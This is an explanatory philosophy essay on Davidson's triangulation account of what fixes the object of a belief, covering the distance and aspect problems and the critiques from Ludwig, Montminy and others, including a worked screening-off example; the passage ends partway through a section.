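# Triangulation and the choice of the cause that fixes what a belief is about

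## Why does a belief have many causes but seem to be about one thing?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) held that the simplest beliefs are about whatever typically causes them. But any belief has many causes and is about hardly any of them. Triangulation is Davidson's account of which cause a belief is about. From 1982 onwards, he argued that it is the one to which two creatures both respond while also responding to each other.

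A woman looks over a gate, sees a cow and says "There's a cow". Her belief and her sentence have many causes. Light bounced off the cow and formed an image on her retina, which set off activity in her optic nerve and brain. Before that, the cow had to wander into the field, and its ancestors had to breed. Earlier causes include the first mammals and the formation of the Earth. Davidson wrote in *Externalisms* that the cause of such a belief could be "anything from the stimulation of nerve endings to the original big bang". Without the light or the cow's great-grandmother, the woman would not have formed the belief. Yet her belief is about the cow, and she can have it even if she has never heard of a retina.

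The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be true, and it determines the conditions under which the belief is true. The object of a belief is the thing, kind or event in the world that the belief is about. Suppose the animal in the field is really a plaster model. The woman's belief is false if it is about a cow, but it may well be true if it is about the pattern of light on her retina, since a good model produces the same pattern as a cow would. So choosing which cause the belief is about also determines what counts as a mistake.

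Davidson was an externalist, meaning that he thought content depends partly on things outside the thinker. He distinguished two kinds of externalism and accepted a version of each. Social externalists hold that content depends on dealings with other thinkers, while perceptual externalists hold that certain thoughts are necessarily connected to the features of the world that make them true. In an extreme application of his view, Davidson imagined lightning destroying his body in a swamp and at the same moment turning a dead tree into an exact replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson did, but Davidson denied that it had any thoughts because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, it lacks the causal history that would connect it with the world and with other people.

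A belief's history helps determine what it is about, but we still need to know which part of that history does so. Tyler Burge, whose perceptual externalism was close to Davidson's, had proposed that the "normal" cause of a perceptual belief fixes its content. Davidson thought this was right as far as it went, but he objected that Burge gave no way to tell which cause is the normal one and no serious account of error.

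### Understanding a stranger from scratch

Davidson came to the topic of causes through his work on language. He wanted to know what it is for words to mean what they do, and he approached the question through a thought experiment he called radical interpretation. An interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language. She has no dictionary or bilingual friend, and she doesn't know in detail what the speaker believes, but she can watch what he does and what goes on around him. Davidson also assumed that she can tell when the speaker holds a sentence to be true, even before she knows what it means.

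Suppose the stranger says "Vache" when a cow comes past. The word might mean that a cow is there, and he believes that one is. It might mean that a horse is there, and he has mistaken the cow for a horse. Or it might mean that rain is coming, and he believes that cows walk about before rain. Each pairing of a meaning with a belief explains the utterance equally well. The interpreter could work out either his meanings or his beliefs if she knew the other, but she starts with neither. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", meaning and belief, and she can observe only their combined effect.

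The interpreter can solve this problem by holding one unknown, belief, fixed and solving for the other. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson took this method from Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory. The interpreter assumes that the speaker believes, about what is in front of him, roughly what she would believe in his place. Philosophers call this half of the principle of charity correspondence. The other half, coherence, is the assumption that the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent and that he reasons more or less logically. The name "charity" is a little misleading, since the principle has nothing to do with kindness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, an interpreter who cannot find enough consistency in someone's behaviour has nothing to interpret.

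With charity in place, the interpreter notes that on Saturday at noon the stranger held "Vache" true while a cow stood in plain view. After enough such cases, she generalises that he holds "Vache" true when, and only when, he can see a cow. She takes this as support for a claim about meaning, that "Vache", when he utters it, is true if and only if there is a cow that he can see. She tests the claim against the rest of his talk and revises as she goes.

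Suppose that one foggy morning the speaker says "Vache" to a boulder. Charity allows the interpreter to attribute this to a false belief, if that makes better sense of him overall, rather than decide that the word means "cow, or boulder in fog". Ellis points out how much this matters to Davidson's picture of belief. The interpreter needs the speaker's beliefs to explain what he says when he gets something wrong. As long as the two agree, she can explain it almost entirely by what his words mean and what is happening around them.

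An interpreter can identify the object of a basic belief only by finding what in the surroundings keeps prompting it. Davidson held that these causes both reveal the belief's content and help determine it. His argument rests on the premise that there is no more to meaning than a suitably equipped person could learn by observation, which *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (Verheggen, 2017) puts at the start of his project. If an interpreter can discover everything there is to meaning, then meaning depends on the evidence she has to use.

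Ellis objects that Davidson rarely defends the assumption that the mind is open to interpretation in this way, and that the little defence he gives already relies on that assumption. This objection is fair against the argument from interpretation taken alone, because anyone who thinks that beliefs are private will not give up that view on hearing how an interpreter would have to proceed.

But Davidson had two other reasons for linking cause and content, one from perception and the other from learning. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) wrote that perceiving that it is snowing means that the falling snow causes one, through the senses and in the right way, to believe that it is snowing. Sensations play a part, but they are not evidence from which one infers the snow. When a child learns "cow" by hearing it in the presence of cows, the lessons give the sound its meaning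 for her, rather than helping her match it to a meaning she already grasps. Even if her teacher pointed at plaster cows by mistake, the sound will mean, for her, whatever she learned to connect it with. She can hardly misapply the word at the start, though she can later.

The claim covers only the most basic beliefs, such as a child's first thoughts about dogs, fire or the colour red. It concerns only their typical causes, so a cow need not cause every utterance of "cow".

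### Nerve endings or cows?

Davidson adapted radical interpretation from his teacher, W. V. O. Quine, and the two spent years disagreeing about which causes an interpreter should match. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears a native speaker call out "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs by. He argued that the linguist should match stimulations of the senses rather than the rabbit. A sentence's stimulus meaning for a speaker consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. Quine chose stimulations because a counterfeit rabbit can stimulate the eye exactly as a real one does, while a single real rabbit stimulates it differently as the light and the angle change, as he explains in a passage that Vilardo (2022) quotes in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*.

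Davidson later named this the proximal theory of meaning, after the causes at or near the surface of the body. He called his own the distal theory, after causes in the environment, such as rabbits and cows. On the distal theory, two speakers mean the same by their sentences when the same objects and events would lead both to assent or dissent.

Quine's choice of stimulation makes error easy to handle, as a case that the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal put to Davidson shows. A linguist suspects that "Gavagai" means that there is a rabbit, and she asks "Gavagai?" while looking at one. A tree hides the rabbit from the native speaker, who says no. If she matches speakers by the objects around them, his answer counts against a correct translation. If she matches them by stimulation, his answer is no puzzle, because a view of a tree trunk is among the stimulations that prompt dissent. According to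 *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity* (James, 2016), Davidson admitted in his reply to Føllesdal that he had created the problem of error for himself when he gave up proximal stimuli.

In *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Bergström illustrates the same weakness with an everyday case. He looks out of the window and says "It's raining", but he is seeing someone water the lawn with a hose. The hose caused his belief. If the cause of a belief determines its content, his sentence seems to be about a hose and true, although it is obviously about rain and false.

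Davidson can reply that a hose is not the typical cause of that sentence. This is a good reply, and it also helps with a harder case of Bergström's. A man has learned to say "That's red" in the usual way, but then something, perhaps a pair of odd spectacles, makes green things stimulate his eyes as red things used to. Bergström thinks that on the distal theory the man's word now means "green", which seems wrong. But if the typical causes include the ones from which he learned the word, the distal theorist can agree that he still means "red" and is making mistakes, at least for a good while. However, calling a cause typical means grouping many occasions as the same kind, so the reply needs an account of what makes them the same kind.

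The proximal theory has problems too. The most obvious is that two people can't share a stimulation, because each has their own nerve endings. Even if their receptors could correspond one to one, it is hard to see why that should matter to whether they mean the same thing, as Quine himself said in 1965. A translator also doesn't know the pattern of stimulation in a speaker's eyes, or in her own. She goes by what she sees and assumes that the speaker sees it too, which, as Davidson pointed out, is the distal method in practice.

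Davidson's deeper worry was scepticism. As Greimann (2005) reconstructs the argument, if stimulation fixes meaning, a linguist could interpret a speaker correctly and still find him massively wrong about the world, and she might then wonder whether she is too. Bergström replies that the argument only works if two people can have the same stimulus meaning, which he says they cannot. He proposes instead that two people mean the same by a sentence when they are disposed to assent to it on the same occasions, while each person's private stimulations explain the disposition. Davidson had already called a theory of roughly this kind a distal theory in disguise. Bergström denies this because his revised definition mentions no distal objects. But it does mention shared occasions, and Davidson seems to be right on this point, since it is difficult to say what two people share on those occasions except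 the rain or the rabbit.

Quine moved some way towards Davidson. He dropped the demand that speakers share stimulations and later wrote that his position in semantics was "as distal as" Davidson's. To explain how people with different nerves agree about rabbits, he appealed to natural selection, which has given people similar standards of what resembles what. Vilardo thinks that their exchange prompted many of these changes, but that Quine never took up Davidson's question of what fixes the content of an utterance, because he was interested in how sensory evidence leads to science.

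### Distance and aspect

Calling the cause of a belief "distal" leaves open which distal cause is meant. Bergström noticed that Davidson writes of causal chains that "originate" with an event such as a rabbit scurrying by, though surely they go back much further. If we stop at the rabbit because the sentence is about rabbits, we are choosing the cause by what the sentence is about, not by anything in the causal chain. Quine had raised a similar doubt in conversation. Davidson had first proposed that the content of a simple sentence was the "common cause" of one speaker's various utterances of it, and Quine asked how that was supposed to isolate anything. Davidson later conceded the point.

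Davidson came to think that the causes of a solitary creature's responses are "doubly indeterminate: with respect to width and with respect to distance". Verheggen gave these two difficulties their current names.

The distance problem is the question of which link in the causal chain a belief is about. For the woman at the gate, the candidates include the cow's ancestors, the cow, the light and the image on her retina.

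The aspect problem is the question of which feature or part of that link the belief is about. If the right link is the cow, we still have to explain why the woman's belief is about the cow and not about an animal, a hairy surface, a large moving shape, or the front half of a cow, since she has met all of these whenever she has met a cow. More examples will rule out some candidates, but, as Davidson remarked, any set of causes has endless properties in common. Appealing to the feature by which she groups her cases raises the same problem, because we can observe only her responses, and we would have to explain what makes her response "cow" today relevantly like the one she gave yesterday.

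Solving the distance problem does not solve this one. Even if we could prove that her belief is about something in the field and not something in her eye, we might not know whether it is about the cow or its hide. The difference matters because it affects whether she is making a mistake. If the woman says "cow" to both real cows and good plaster models, she may have the concept of a cow and sometimes make mistakes, or she may have a broader concept that covers both and make none. There is nothing wrong with the broader concept, and the model is just as distal as the cow.

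An interpreter who knows far more than the speaker can identify more links in the causal chain behind the speaker's belief, and more features of each link, so she has more candidates for what the belief is about. Her choice among them determines whether she finds the speaker right or wrong, sometimes because of differences the speaker could not detect.

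## How is a second observer supposed to fix what a belief is about?

Triangulation began as a comparison, and Davidson took almost twenty years to turn it into an account of what beliefs are about. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued instead that only creatures with a language can have beliefs. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then turn the pocket out and find nothing. You are surprised, and Davidson thought that surprise takes more than losing one belief and gaining another. You have to notice that what you believed was false, which requires the concept of a belief, a state that can be true or false depending on how things are. He held that a creature must be capable of this kind of surprise to have any beliefs at all, and that it can get the idea of a truth independent of its own opinion only by communicating with others.

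Davidson admitted that he could not prove this last step and offered a comparison instead. A man bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he is free to move, he can work out the distance by taking a bearing from each end of a line of known length. Davidson suggested that our sense of an objective world comes from "another sort of triangulation", with a creature at each end of the line and language connecting them.

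In *The Second Person* (1992), Davidson used the triangle to locate causes. A dog that gets food whenever a bell rings will soon salivate at the sound. We say it is responding to the bell, but it would also salivate if we made the air near its ears vibrate in the right way without a bell. The cause nearest the dog is the most reliable one, so it seems to be the best candidate for the stimulus. He explains that we nevertheless choose the bell because we find the ringings similar to one another, and the salivations too. We can't easily observe the patterns in the dog's nerves, and we would struggle to say what they have in common without mentioning bells.

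The same goes for a child who is learning to say "table". She finds tables similar, we find tables similar, and we find her utterances of "table" similar. If we draw one line from her to what she is responding to and another from us to what we are responding to, the lines cross at the table. Davidson thought that without a second creature, the question of what the child is responding to has no answer. In his words, "the solipsist's world can be any size". He stressed that he was therefore not describing a way of finding out what she had been responding to all along.

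Davidson now used "common cause" to mean a cause that two creatures share. In his earlier proposal, which Quine had questioned, it meant a cause behind a single speaker's utterances. Davidson later explained that he had not appreciated the importance of the social element when he made that proposal.

*Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991) explains why the second creature has to respond to the first as well as to the table. A creature sorts things by responding to some of them in the same way, but its responses can't also settle which responses count as the same. Only someone observing them can supply that standard. Davidson concluded that knowledge of our own minds, of other people's minds and of the world around us each requires the other two. *Epistemology Externalized*, from the same year, applies the triangle to teaching. The teacher rewards the learner's sounds when they fit the situation,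 and those sounds get their content from the cause that teacher and learner share. *The Emergence of Thought*, a lecture from 1993, presents triangulation as something that can exist before thought, and *Externalisms* puts the parts together.

### What Burge and Kripke left out

Davidson thought that two existing accounts each had half of what he needed. One was Burge's appeal to the "normal" cause. Burge had remarked that choosing the light on the retina as the cause would make our description of the content very complicated. In *Epistemology Externalized*, Davidson asked for whom it would be complicated. All the patterns of light that cows cast on retinas have something in common, but people find it easy to group cows together and hard to group the patterns. So which cause counts as "normal" depends on how somebody groups causes, and Burge had not specified who that was.

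Saul Kripke proposed a social answer in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), though he offered it tentatively and on Wittgenstein's behalf. On this account, a person understands a sentence if she uses it in the situations where other people would. A child has mastered "table" when she says it where adults would. Davidson agreed that mistakes only make sense against a social background, but he didn't think conformity was enough. All the sunflowers in a field turn towards the sun, but none of them is following a rule. It is also unclear why anyone ought to speak as her neighbours do. They may punish her if she doesn't, but that only teaches her that they dislike what she did. Following the philosopher Warren Goldfarb, Davidson also asked how we can tell whether two speakers are going on in the same way as each other if we can't tell whether one speaker is going on in the same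 way as before.

Kripke's account also explains at best when two people mean the same thing, not what they mean. Davidson blamed this on Kripke's examples, most of which come from arithmetic, where there is nothing like a cow or a table to look at.

### Building the triangle

In a hypothetical example, two creatures, A and B, are in a field where cows pass by. When a cow appears, A makes the sound "Cow" and B makes the sound "Vache". Neither has any thoughts yet, so these are just habits.

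A makes the same sound for one cow as for the next, so cows form a similarity class for A, and they do for B as well. The two creatures needn't respond in the same way. A might run where B cowers. But A's responses tend to come at the same times and places as B's, and the cow causes both. The image on A's retina has no effect on B, and the two creatures don't share brain activity or the light that enters their eyes, so none of these can be the common cause.

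So far, only an onlooker has noticed that the responses coincide. Davidson therefore adds that each creature comes to associate the other's responses with things in the world. When B hears "Cow", it expects a cow. Suppose that A says "Cow" to a plaster model, while B, which has a keener sense of smell, does not respond. B's expectation fails, and B is in a position to notice that the two creatures, which usually respond together, have not done so this time. This does not show which of them is right. Davidson wanted only to make sense of how a response could be right or wrong, and he thought the contrast between the many cases of agreement and the few of divergence was enough for that.

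In Davidson's own example, he watches a lioness stalk a gazelle. She changes course to intercept it and it changes course to escape, so he says she is attending to the gazelle. He could check this by watching how other lionesses respond to gazelles on other occasions, but he would still be choosing the gazelle because it catches his own attention.

When a second lioness joins the chase, the observer can now match her movements with the first lioness's at the same times and places, and look for what is causing both. If one of them veers off, he can say that she has made a mistake. The lionesses themselves can't yet say or think this. Then they cooperate to corner the gazelle, and each watches how the other reacts when the gazelle dodges. Each lioness is now sorting the other's responses, which the observer previously had to do for them.

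What counts as a similar response now depends on the animals' interests and no longer on Davidson's own, which he thought was perhaps the most important gain and the easiest to miss. We still have to say what makes two of a lioness's responses seem similar to her partner, but that difficulty belongs to the aspect problem. The example matters for the distance problem because the gazelle affects both animals, while what happens in one animal's eye affects the other only through the first animal's behavior.

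### Locating the cause and having the idea of a mistake

Davidson did not believe that lionesses have beliefs about gazelles, however well they hunt. Triangulation has two roles in his account, and hunting fulfils only one of them. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (Montminy 2003) quotes his reply to a critic, in which he wrote that society provides both "the awareness of the possibility of being wrong" and the public stimuli that perceptual beliefs are about.

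To locate the cause, we need two creatures that respond to it and to each other. Verheggen (2019), in *Donald Davidson: Looking Back, Looking Forward*, calls this primitive triangulation, and many animals do it. In a school of fish, each reacts almost instantly to the movements of the others. Some monkeys make different sounds for eagles, snakes and lions, and other monkeys hide, run or climb a tree according to the sound, even if they haven't seen the danger. Davidson also described an African bird that can't break into beehives, so it leads human honey-hunters to them, corrects their course if they stray, and gets a share of the honey. He saw no reason to credit even this bird with beliefs or intentions, because nothing it does suggests that it has the idea of an intention failing or a belief being false.

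Davidson thought creatures need linguistic triangulation to have the idea of being wrong. B can respond differently from A without supposing that either of them is wrong. To suppose that, each must take the other to have the same object in mind. Davidson argued in *The Second Person* that they can only know this about each other if they communicate. They don't have to share a language to do so. If the only two speakers in the world spoke Sherpa and English, they could still communicate as long as each could interpret the other.

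So primitive triangulation is necessary for thought but not sufficient, and thought also requires language. Davidson called this answer unhelpful, since anything that has a language already has thoughts. But he doubted we could give a much better one. We can describe a newborn in terms of nerves and movements, and an adult in terms of beliefs and desires, but he thought we lack the words for what comes in between.

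Verheggen sees a closer connection between the two jobs. On her reading, primitive triangulation lets us describe two creatures as responding to something in their surroundings, which solves the distance problem. It does not settle which aspect of that thing they are responding to. Only the creatures themselves can settle that, by disagreeing about particular cases and resolving some of these disagreements. An example from *Epistemology Externalized* shows how this might happen. A speaker who says "Raton" when he sees mice also says it when he sees a clockwork mouse. The interpreter can open the toy, show him the mechanism and see whether he takes the word back. If he does, they have narrowed down what the word applies to, and he has shown that he can tell a mouse from something that only seemed to be one.

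### The argument in steps

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, gives a separate argument for each of the two jobs. The argument from error is that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of a belief, and so the concept of error. It can have the concept of error only if its life gives it some use for that concept, which requires that it is, or has been, in communication with another creature that shares its language. The argument about locating the cause has more steps, which are slightly condensed below.

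1. Whatever a creature means or thinks must ultimately rest on facts about how it interacts with its surroundings, described without any mention of meaning or thought.
2. So a creature can have a thought about its surroundings only if those facts settle what the object of the thought is.
3. To settle this, they must pick out a common cause of some common response of the creature's, and that cause must be a better candidate than any other.
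4. When a creature interacts with its surroundings alone, its responses have many common causes, and there are many ways of grouping the responses themselves. The facts favour none of these candidates over the others.
5. So a creature's interaction with its surroundings alone is not enough to give it thoughts about them.
6. When two creatures interact with each other and with their surroundings, the facts can pick out the common cause of a response that they share.
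7. So a creature needs interaction of this kind to have thoughts about its surroundings.
8. The interaction must be complex enough to justify attributing thoughts to the creatures, and only communication is complex enough.
9. So a creature can have thoughts about its surroundings only if it is, or has been, in communication with another.
10. A creature that cannot think about its surroundings cannot think at all.
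11. So only a creature that is, or has been, in communication with another can think.

Ludwig mainly objects to step 6, because he thinks that two creatures' responses have many common causes, just as one creature's do. But even if he is wrong, the words "or has been" need defending, because the premises concern what it takes for the facts to settle what a belief is about, and the claim that the creature must have met someone goes further than that.

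### Must the meeting have happened?

Montminy tests this claim with a Robinson Crusoe who, unlike the one in the novel, has always lived alone. He sometimes sees a banana and says "banana". Montminy grants, for the sake of argument, that he has all the verbal habits of an ordinary English speaker, however he acquired them. Davidson had considered such a person in a footnote to *The Second Person*. He took Kripke to allow that a Crusoe could speak a language as long as we could include him in a society, even if he never belonged to one. Davidson denied that this was possible for a "pure" Crusoe who had never communicated with anybody.

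The best reading of Davidson is that a thinker must have triangulated in the past and must still be able to, which Montminy calls the strong community view. Davidson can't have meant that people think only in company, because the Crusoe of the novel goes on thinking after the shipwreck. The philosopher John Heil suggested that a thinker needs only to have interpreters available, but Montminy points out that they are no more available to the shipwrecked Crusoe than to someone who has always been alone. Montminy argues that Davidson's reasons support at most a moderate community view, on which it is enough to be able to triangulate.

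Suppose Robinson looks at a banana and says "banana" shortly before he first meets Friday, and does exactly the same some time after they meet. On the strong view, only the later utterance is about a banana. But Montminy asks us to suppose that the two situations differ only in Robinson's history. If Friday had arrived earlier, he could have established then that they were both responding to bananas, so it is unclear why his later arrival should matter.

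Ludwig reaches a similar conclusion by considering what it is to have a concept. Having a concept means being able to apply it in the right circumstances, and we check for this ability by looking at what someone can do, not how she came to be able to do it. He thinks Davidson should agree, because a radical interpreter who knew everything about a creature's dispositions and surroundings could interpret it without asking about its past.

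Davidson could answer that two things can be exactly alike now and still differ because of their histories. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, because the mint did not print it. He denied thoughts to Swampman on similar grounds, and Verheggen argues in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* that Davidson's externalism was always historical as well as social. But unlike Swampman, who has never seen a banana, Robinson has been looking at them all his life. We could require a thinker to have a history with the world and still count Robinson as a thinker, a possibility Montminy leaves open. Davidson still needs a reason why that history must include another person.

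His best reason is that a meeting with Friday would help decide what "banana" means, not just reveal it. This fits Verheggen's view that speakers fix the causes of their utterances by settling disagreements. Suppose Robinson has no settled habit of either calling plantains bananas or refusing to. One visitor might persuade him to count them as bananas, and another might persuade him not to. We can't infer what he meant before either conversation from what he would say after it. On this view, Montminy is also wrong to suppose that the meeting could leave everything but Robinson's history unchanged, because arguing about plantains would teach Robinson to distinguish cases he did not distinguish before.

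This is a good reply to the aspect problem, but a much weaker one to the distance problem. Visitors may disagree about plantains, but any visitor would respond to the same fruit as Robinson, and none would respond to his retinal image. If every conversation he could have would locate the cause in the same place, it is hard to see why he must actually have one. So the moderate view looks more plausible than Davidson's on distance.

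### One person with two viewpoints

Davidson also insisted on the meeting because he thought that without it Robinson could never have got the idea that he might be wrong.

Ludwig objects that one person can have two viewpoints by looking twice. He imagines seeing what he takes to be a man on a hillside, then walking closer and finding, two minutes later, only a small, withered tree. His beliefs that a man was there then and that a tree is there now don't strictly contradict each other. But he also believes that men don't turn into trees, and that withered trees don't take root in a few minutes. He has to give something up, and the sensible choice is the belief that he saw a man, so he discovers his own mistake without anyone's help.

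Montminy describes Robinson learning in similar ways. A stick standing in water looks bent from one angle and straight from another. Every stone he throws into the pond sinks, until one day the pond is frozen and a stone bounces.

Davidson's own examples seem to support this objection. A person who finds his pocket empty can be surprised when he is alone. In the comparison with measuring distance, a man who is free to move can take both bearings himself.

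A defender of Davidson should reply that Ludwig's walker already has beliefs about men and trees, when the question was how anyone comes to have such beliefs. A creature without them responds in one way from far off and in another way from close up. Perhaps it has only changed its response rather than corrected it, as the dog will if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Verheggen argues that a solitary creature can never distinguish a similar cause from one that merely seems similar to it. When Robinson's stone bounces, he may discover that he was wrong about stones, or he may simply start to respond differently on cold days, and he has only his own further responses to decide which.

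Montminy would answer that a believer doesn't have to understand this distinction. It may only need a tendency to adjust its representations in the right way when it meets new evidence, and the capacity to be startled, even if it can't be surprised in Davidson's more demanding sense. This weaker standard would admit animals and young children. Ludwig recalls Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that barks up the wrong tree, apparently because it thinks the squirrel is up there, and we have no better explanation for the barking.

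In *Rational Animals*, Davidson replied that an explanation can be useful without being true. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's movements than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. But the comparison does not prove much. As Davidson noted, we can better explain the missile's movements by saying that people who wanted to destroy aeroplanes designed it, and we often have no better explanation of what the dog does.

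It is also unclear why another creature's response should achieve what Robinson's own later response cannot. If Robinson responds differently tomorrow, we can say that his disposition has changed. If A and B respond differently to the plaster cow, we can equally say that their dispositions differ, as Davidson accepted. He thought that communication solves this problem, because each speaker then treats the other as having a view about the same thing. But Robinson could treat his past self the same way, if he had views then. To rule this out, Davidson has to rely on the argument about locating the cause and say that a solitary man's responses were never about anything, so he has no earlier view to correct.

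That argument in turn depends on the argument from error. Its first premise is that all thought is based on facts that an outside observer could discover. Ludwig points out that Davidson's case for this premise comes from language, which is by nature a means of communicating with others. That case extends to thought in general only if thought requires language, which the argument from error was supposed to establish.

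Verheggen might accept the circle, since in her view a speaker acquires definite meanings and the concept of objective truth together, and neither can be reduced to anything simpler. That makes Davidson's position consistent, but it gives someone who starts out thinking that the solitary Robinson has beliefs about bananas no independent reason to change her mind.

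## Does a second observer settle how far back the cause lies?

Even if a creature's responses can't be about anything without a second creature, the second creature may not settle which cause they are about. Davidson locates the cause by tracing the two creatures' responses back to where their causal histories meet. But two histories that meet at a cow also share everything that brought the cow there, whereas two lines that cross on a map share only one point.

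A second observer limits how near the cause can be, but not how far back it lies. When A and B both respond to a cow, the second observer rules out causes private to one of them, such as the image on A's retina. This leaves the cow as a candidate, along with the open gate it wandered through, its mother, the first mammals and the formation of the Earth, because they all helped to put the cow in the field and so helped to cause both responses.

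Even the near limit needs a qualification, because Davidson's creatures also respond to each other. A mother sees a cow and says "cow", and her child looks up and says it too. The image on the mother's retina led her to speak, and her speaking led the child to speak, so the image is a cause of both responses. To exclude it, we have to follow only the route by which each of them sees the cow, not the route through the other person. This restriction seems fair, and it fits Davidson's description of one line running from the child to the table and another from us to the table. But under this restriction, the interaction plays no part in finding the point where the lines meet. It only lets the creatures match up each other's responses, so that no onlooker has to.

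### Two people watching the news

Ludwig imagines two people watching the news on television who both exclaim at the same moment. A causal chain runs back from each viewer's eyes to the screen. In an old set, a signal controls the electron beam that makes the screen glow. The signal comes by cable or radio from a studio, which is reporting something that happened elsewhere, say a flood. The screen, the signal, the studio and the flood are all common causes of the two exclamations. Ludwig thinks we notice this easily here only because people built the chain, and that every shared response has a similar causal history.

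Repetition could rule out a cause that both viewers share on one evening but not the next. But if they watch the news every night, it doesn't help us choose between the screen, the signal and the studio, because all three are among the causes of their exclamations each time.

Ludwig generalizes the point using an event's past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached the event. Nothing travels faster than light, so only what happened inside that region can have influenced the event. A year before the event, the region is a sphere with a radius of one light year. If the two viewers sit three metres apart, their spheres begin to overlap about five billionths of a second before they speak. A millionth of a second back, the spheres are almost the same, so a second viewer rules out very little of the past.

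Most of what happened inside the cone made no difference to what the viewers said, so it was not among the causes. But Ludwig only needs there to be more than one cause, and there always is. Which one we mention depends on what we take for granted. For example, if a cow came into a field because it was hungry and the gate was open, we mention its hunger when we take the open gate for granted.

Davidson counted remote causes, such as events from before there were any cows, among the candidates for what a solitary creature is responding to. He thought they helped to show that its responses were not about anything in particular. Ludwig replies that if these causes are a problem for one creature, they are just as much a problem for two.

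### The nearest common cause

The natural repair is to choose the nearest of the common causes. Davidson proposed this in 1999, writing of "the nearest mutual cause of the joint reaction", a phrase that Ludwig (2020) quotes and rejects in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. "Nearest" has to mean nearest along the causal chain, not nearest in metres, since a woman leaning on the gate is closer to the gate than to the cow. A statistical test makes this sense of "nearest" more exact.

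The test comes from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). When two things happen together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, he advised looking for a common cause. Suppose several actors in a play fall ill on the same evening. One actor's illness makes it more likely that another is ill too. But once we know that they all ate the same bad food, learning that one is ill doesn't change the probability that another is. Philosophers say that the bad food "screens off" one illness from the other. The test also requires the illnesses to be independent of each other given that the food was good.

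An invented example shows how this would help Davidson. Two observers who can't hear each other look into a field, and each reports correctly 90% of the time whether there is a cow in it. The gate is open half the time. The probability that a cow is in the field is 0.8 if the gate is open and 0.2 if it is shut.

If the gate is open, each observer says "cow" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If their reports were independent, both would say it with probability 0.74 × 0.74, or about 0.55, but the actual probability is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.65. The reports are still correlated because one observer's "cow" is evidence that a cow is there, which raises the probability that the other will say "cow" from 0.74 to about 0.88. Once we know that a cow is there, one observer's report doesn't change the probability of the other's. Each says "cow" with probability 0.9, and both do with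 probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| What we know | Each says "cow" | Both say "cow" | Both would, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| The gate is open | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| The gate is shut | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| A cow is in the field | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| No cow is in the field | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

So if we choose the common cause that makes the two responses independent, we choose the cow rather than the gate, as Davidson needs.

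In *Disjunction and Distality*, the philosophers Roche and Sober note that in a chain running from a distant cause through a dog to the retina and then to a belief, the state of the retina screens off everything earlier in the chain. A's retina would also pass the test for two observers if the cause didn't have to be common to both, because once we know what is on A's retina, B's report tells us nothing more about what A will say. Screening off therefore favours causes closer and closer to the observer, and only the requirement of a common cause rules out the retina. This gives the second observer a better use than intersection alone does. Theorems about when two models of the world must share a latent variable, a quantity that each model infers without observing it, start from a similar condition.

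The cow passes the test neatly only because the example is simple. Suppose it is foggy a quarter of the time and that, when a cow is there, each observer always reports it in clear weather but only 60% of the time in fog. Each then reports the cow 90% of the time overall. If the cow made their reports independent, both would report it 81% of the time (0.9²). They actually both report it 84% of the time (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6²), because fog makes both of them more likely to miss it. Strictly, then, only the cow and the weather together make the reports independent. A defender of the test could accept the common cause that comes closest to making the reports independent, but even this might favour a combination such as a cow on a clear day.

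The news viewers are a more serious difficulty. We can keep the same numbers and replace the open gate with a flood, the cow with pictures of a flood on the screen, and "cow" with "There's been a flood". The channel shows flood pictures with probability 0.8 when there has been a flood and 0.2 when there hasn't, perhaps because someone has used old film. Each viewer is right 90% of the time about what the pictures show. The table is the same, so the test selects the pictures on the screen. But the viewers' beliefs are about the flood. If the film is old, they are wrong, even though they have seen the pictures correctly.

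Ludwig puts the nearest common cause even closer to the viewers, at the light in front of the screen. Neither the light nor the screen is the right answer, but the screen seems better, since the light that enters one viewer's eyes doesn't enter the other's.

Any rule based only on the order and probabilities of the causes, however sophisticated, must be wrong about at least one of the two examples. The causes come in the same order and have the same probabilities in both, but one belief is about the nearer cause and the other is about the more remote one. Roche and Sober reach a similar result for single believers. They tested eight theories on which causes and probabilities alone determine what a belief is about, along with 240 combinations of those theories. Some could place the object of a belief at the right distance, and some could explain how a distant fox can cause a false belief about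 dogs, but none could do both.

Davidson could answer that he was talking only about the simplest beliefs, and that a belief about a flood in another country is not one of them. Verheggen's view allows this reply. She says that once some words have meanings, speakers can use them to fix the meanings of others, so not every word needs its own triangle. The viewers may have learned "flood" from seeing a flooded street or from people explaining the word, and they rely on that meaning when they watch television.

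This is a good defence of Davidson's view about cows, but it doesn't rescue the rule, because much simpler beliefs raise the same difficulty. Suppose two children indoors hear a cow through an open door and both say "cow". The nearest common cause is the vibrating air in the doorway, but neither child is thinking about the doorway. We could reply that on other days they see or touch the cow, so a cow is involved every time and the air in the doorway is not. That is more promising, but it works just as well for one child as for two. So do appeals to perceptual constancy, such as the way a cow keeps looking the same size as it walks away, and to what a creature's senses evolved to detect. If any of these ideas succeeds, we no longer need the second observer to identify the cause.

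### "Banana" and stimulations from bananas

Montminy accepts that the banana causes both Robinson's response and Friday's, while the stimulation of Robinson's eyes causes only Robinson's. But he denies that this settles what Robinson's word "banana" refers to.

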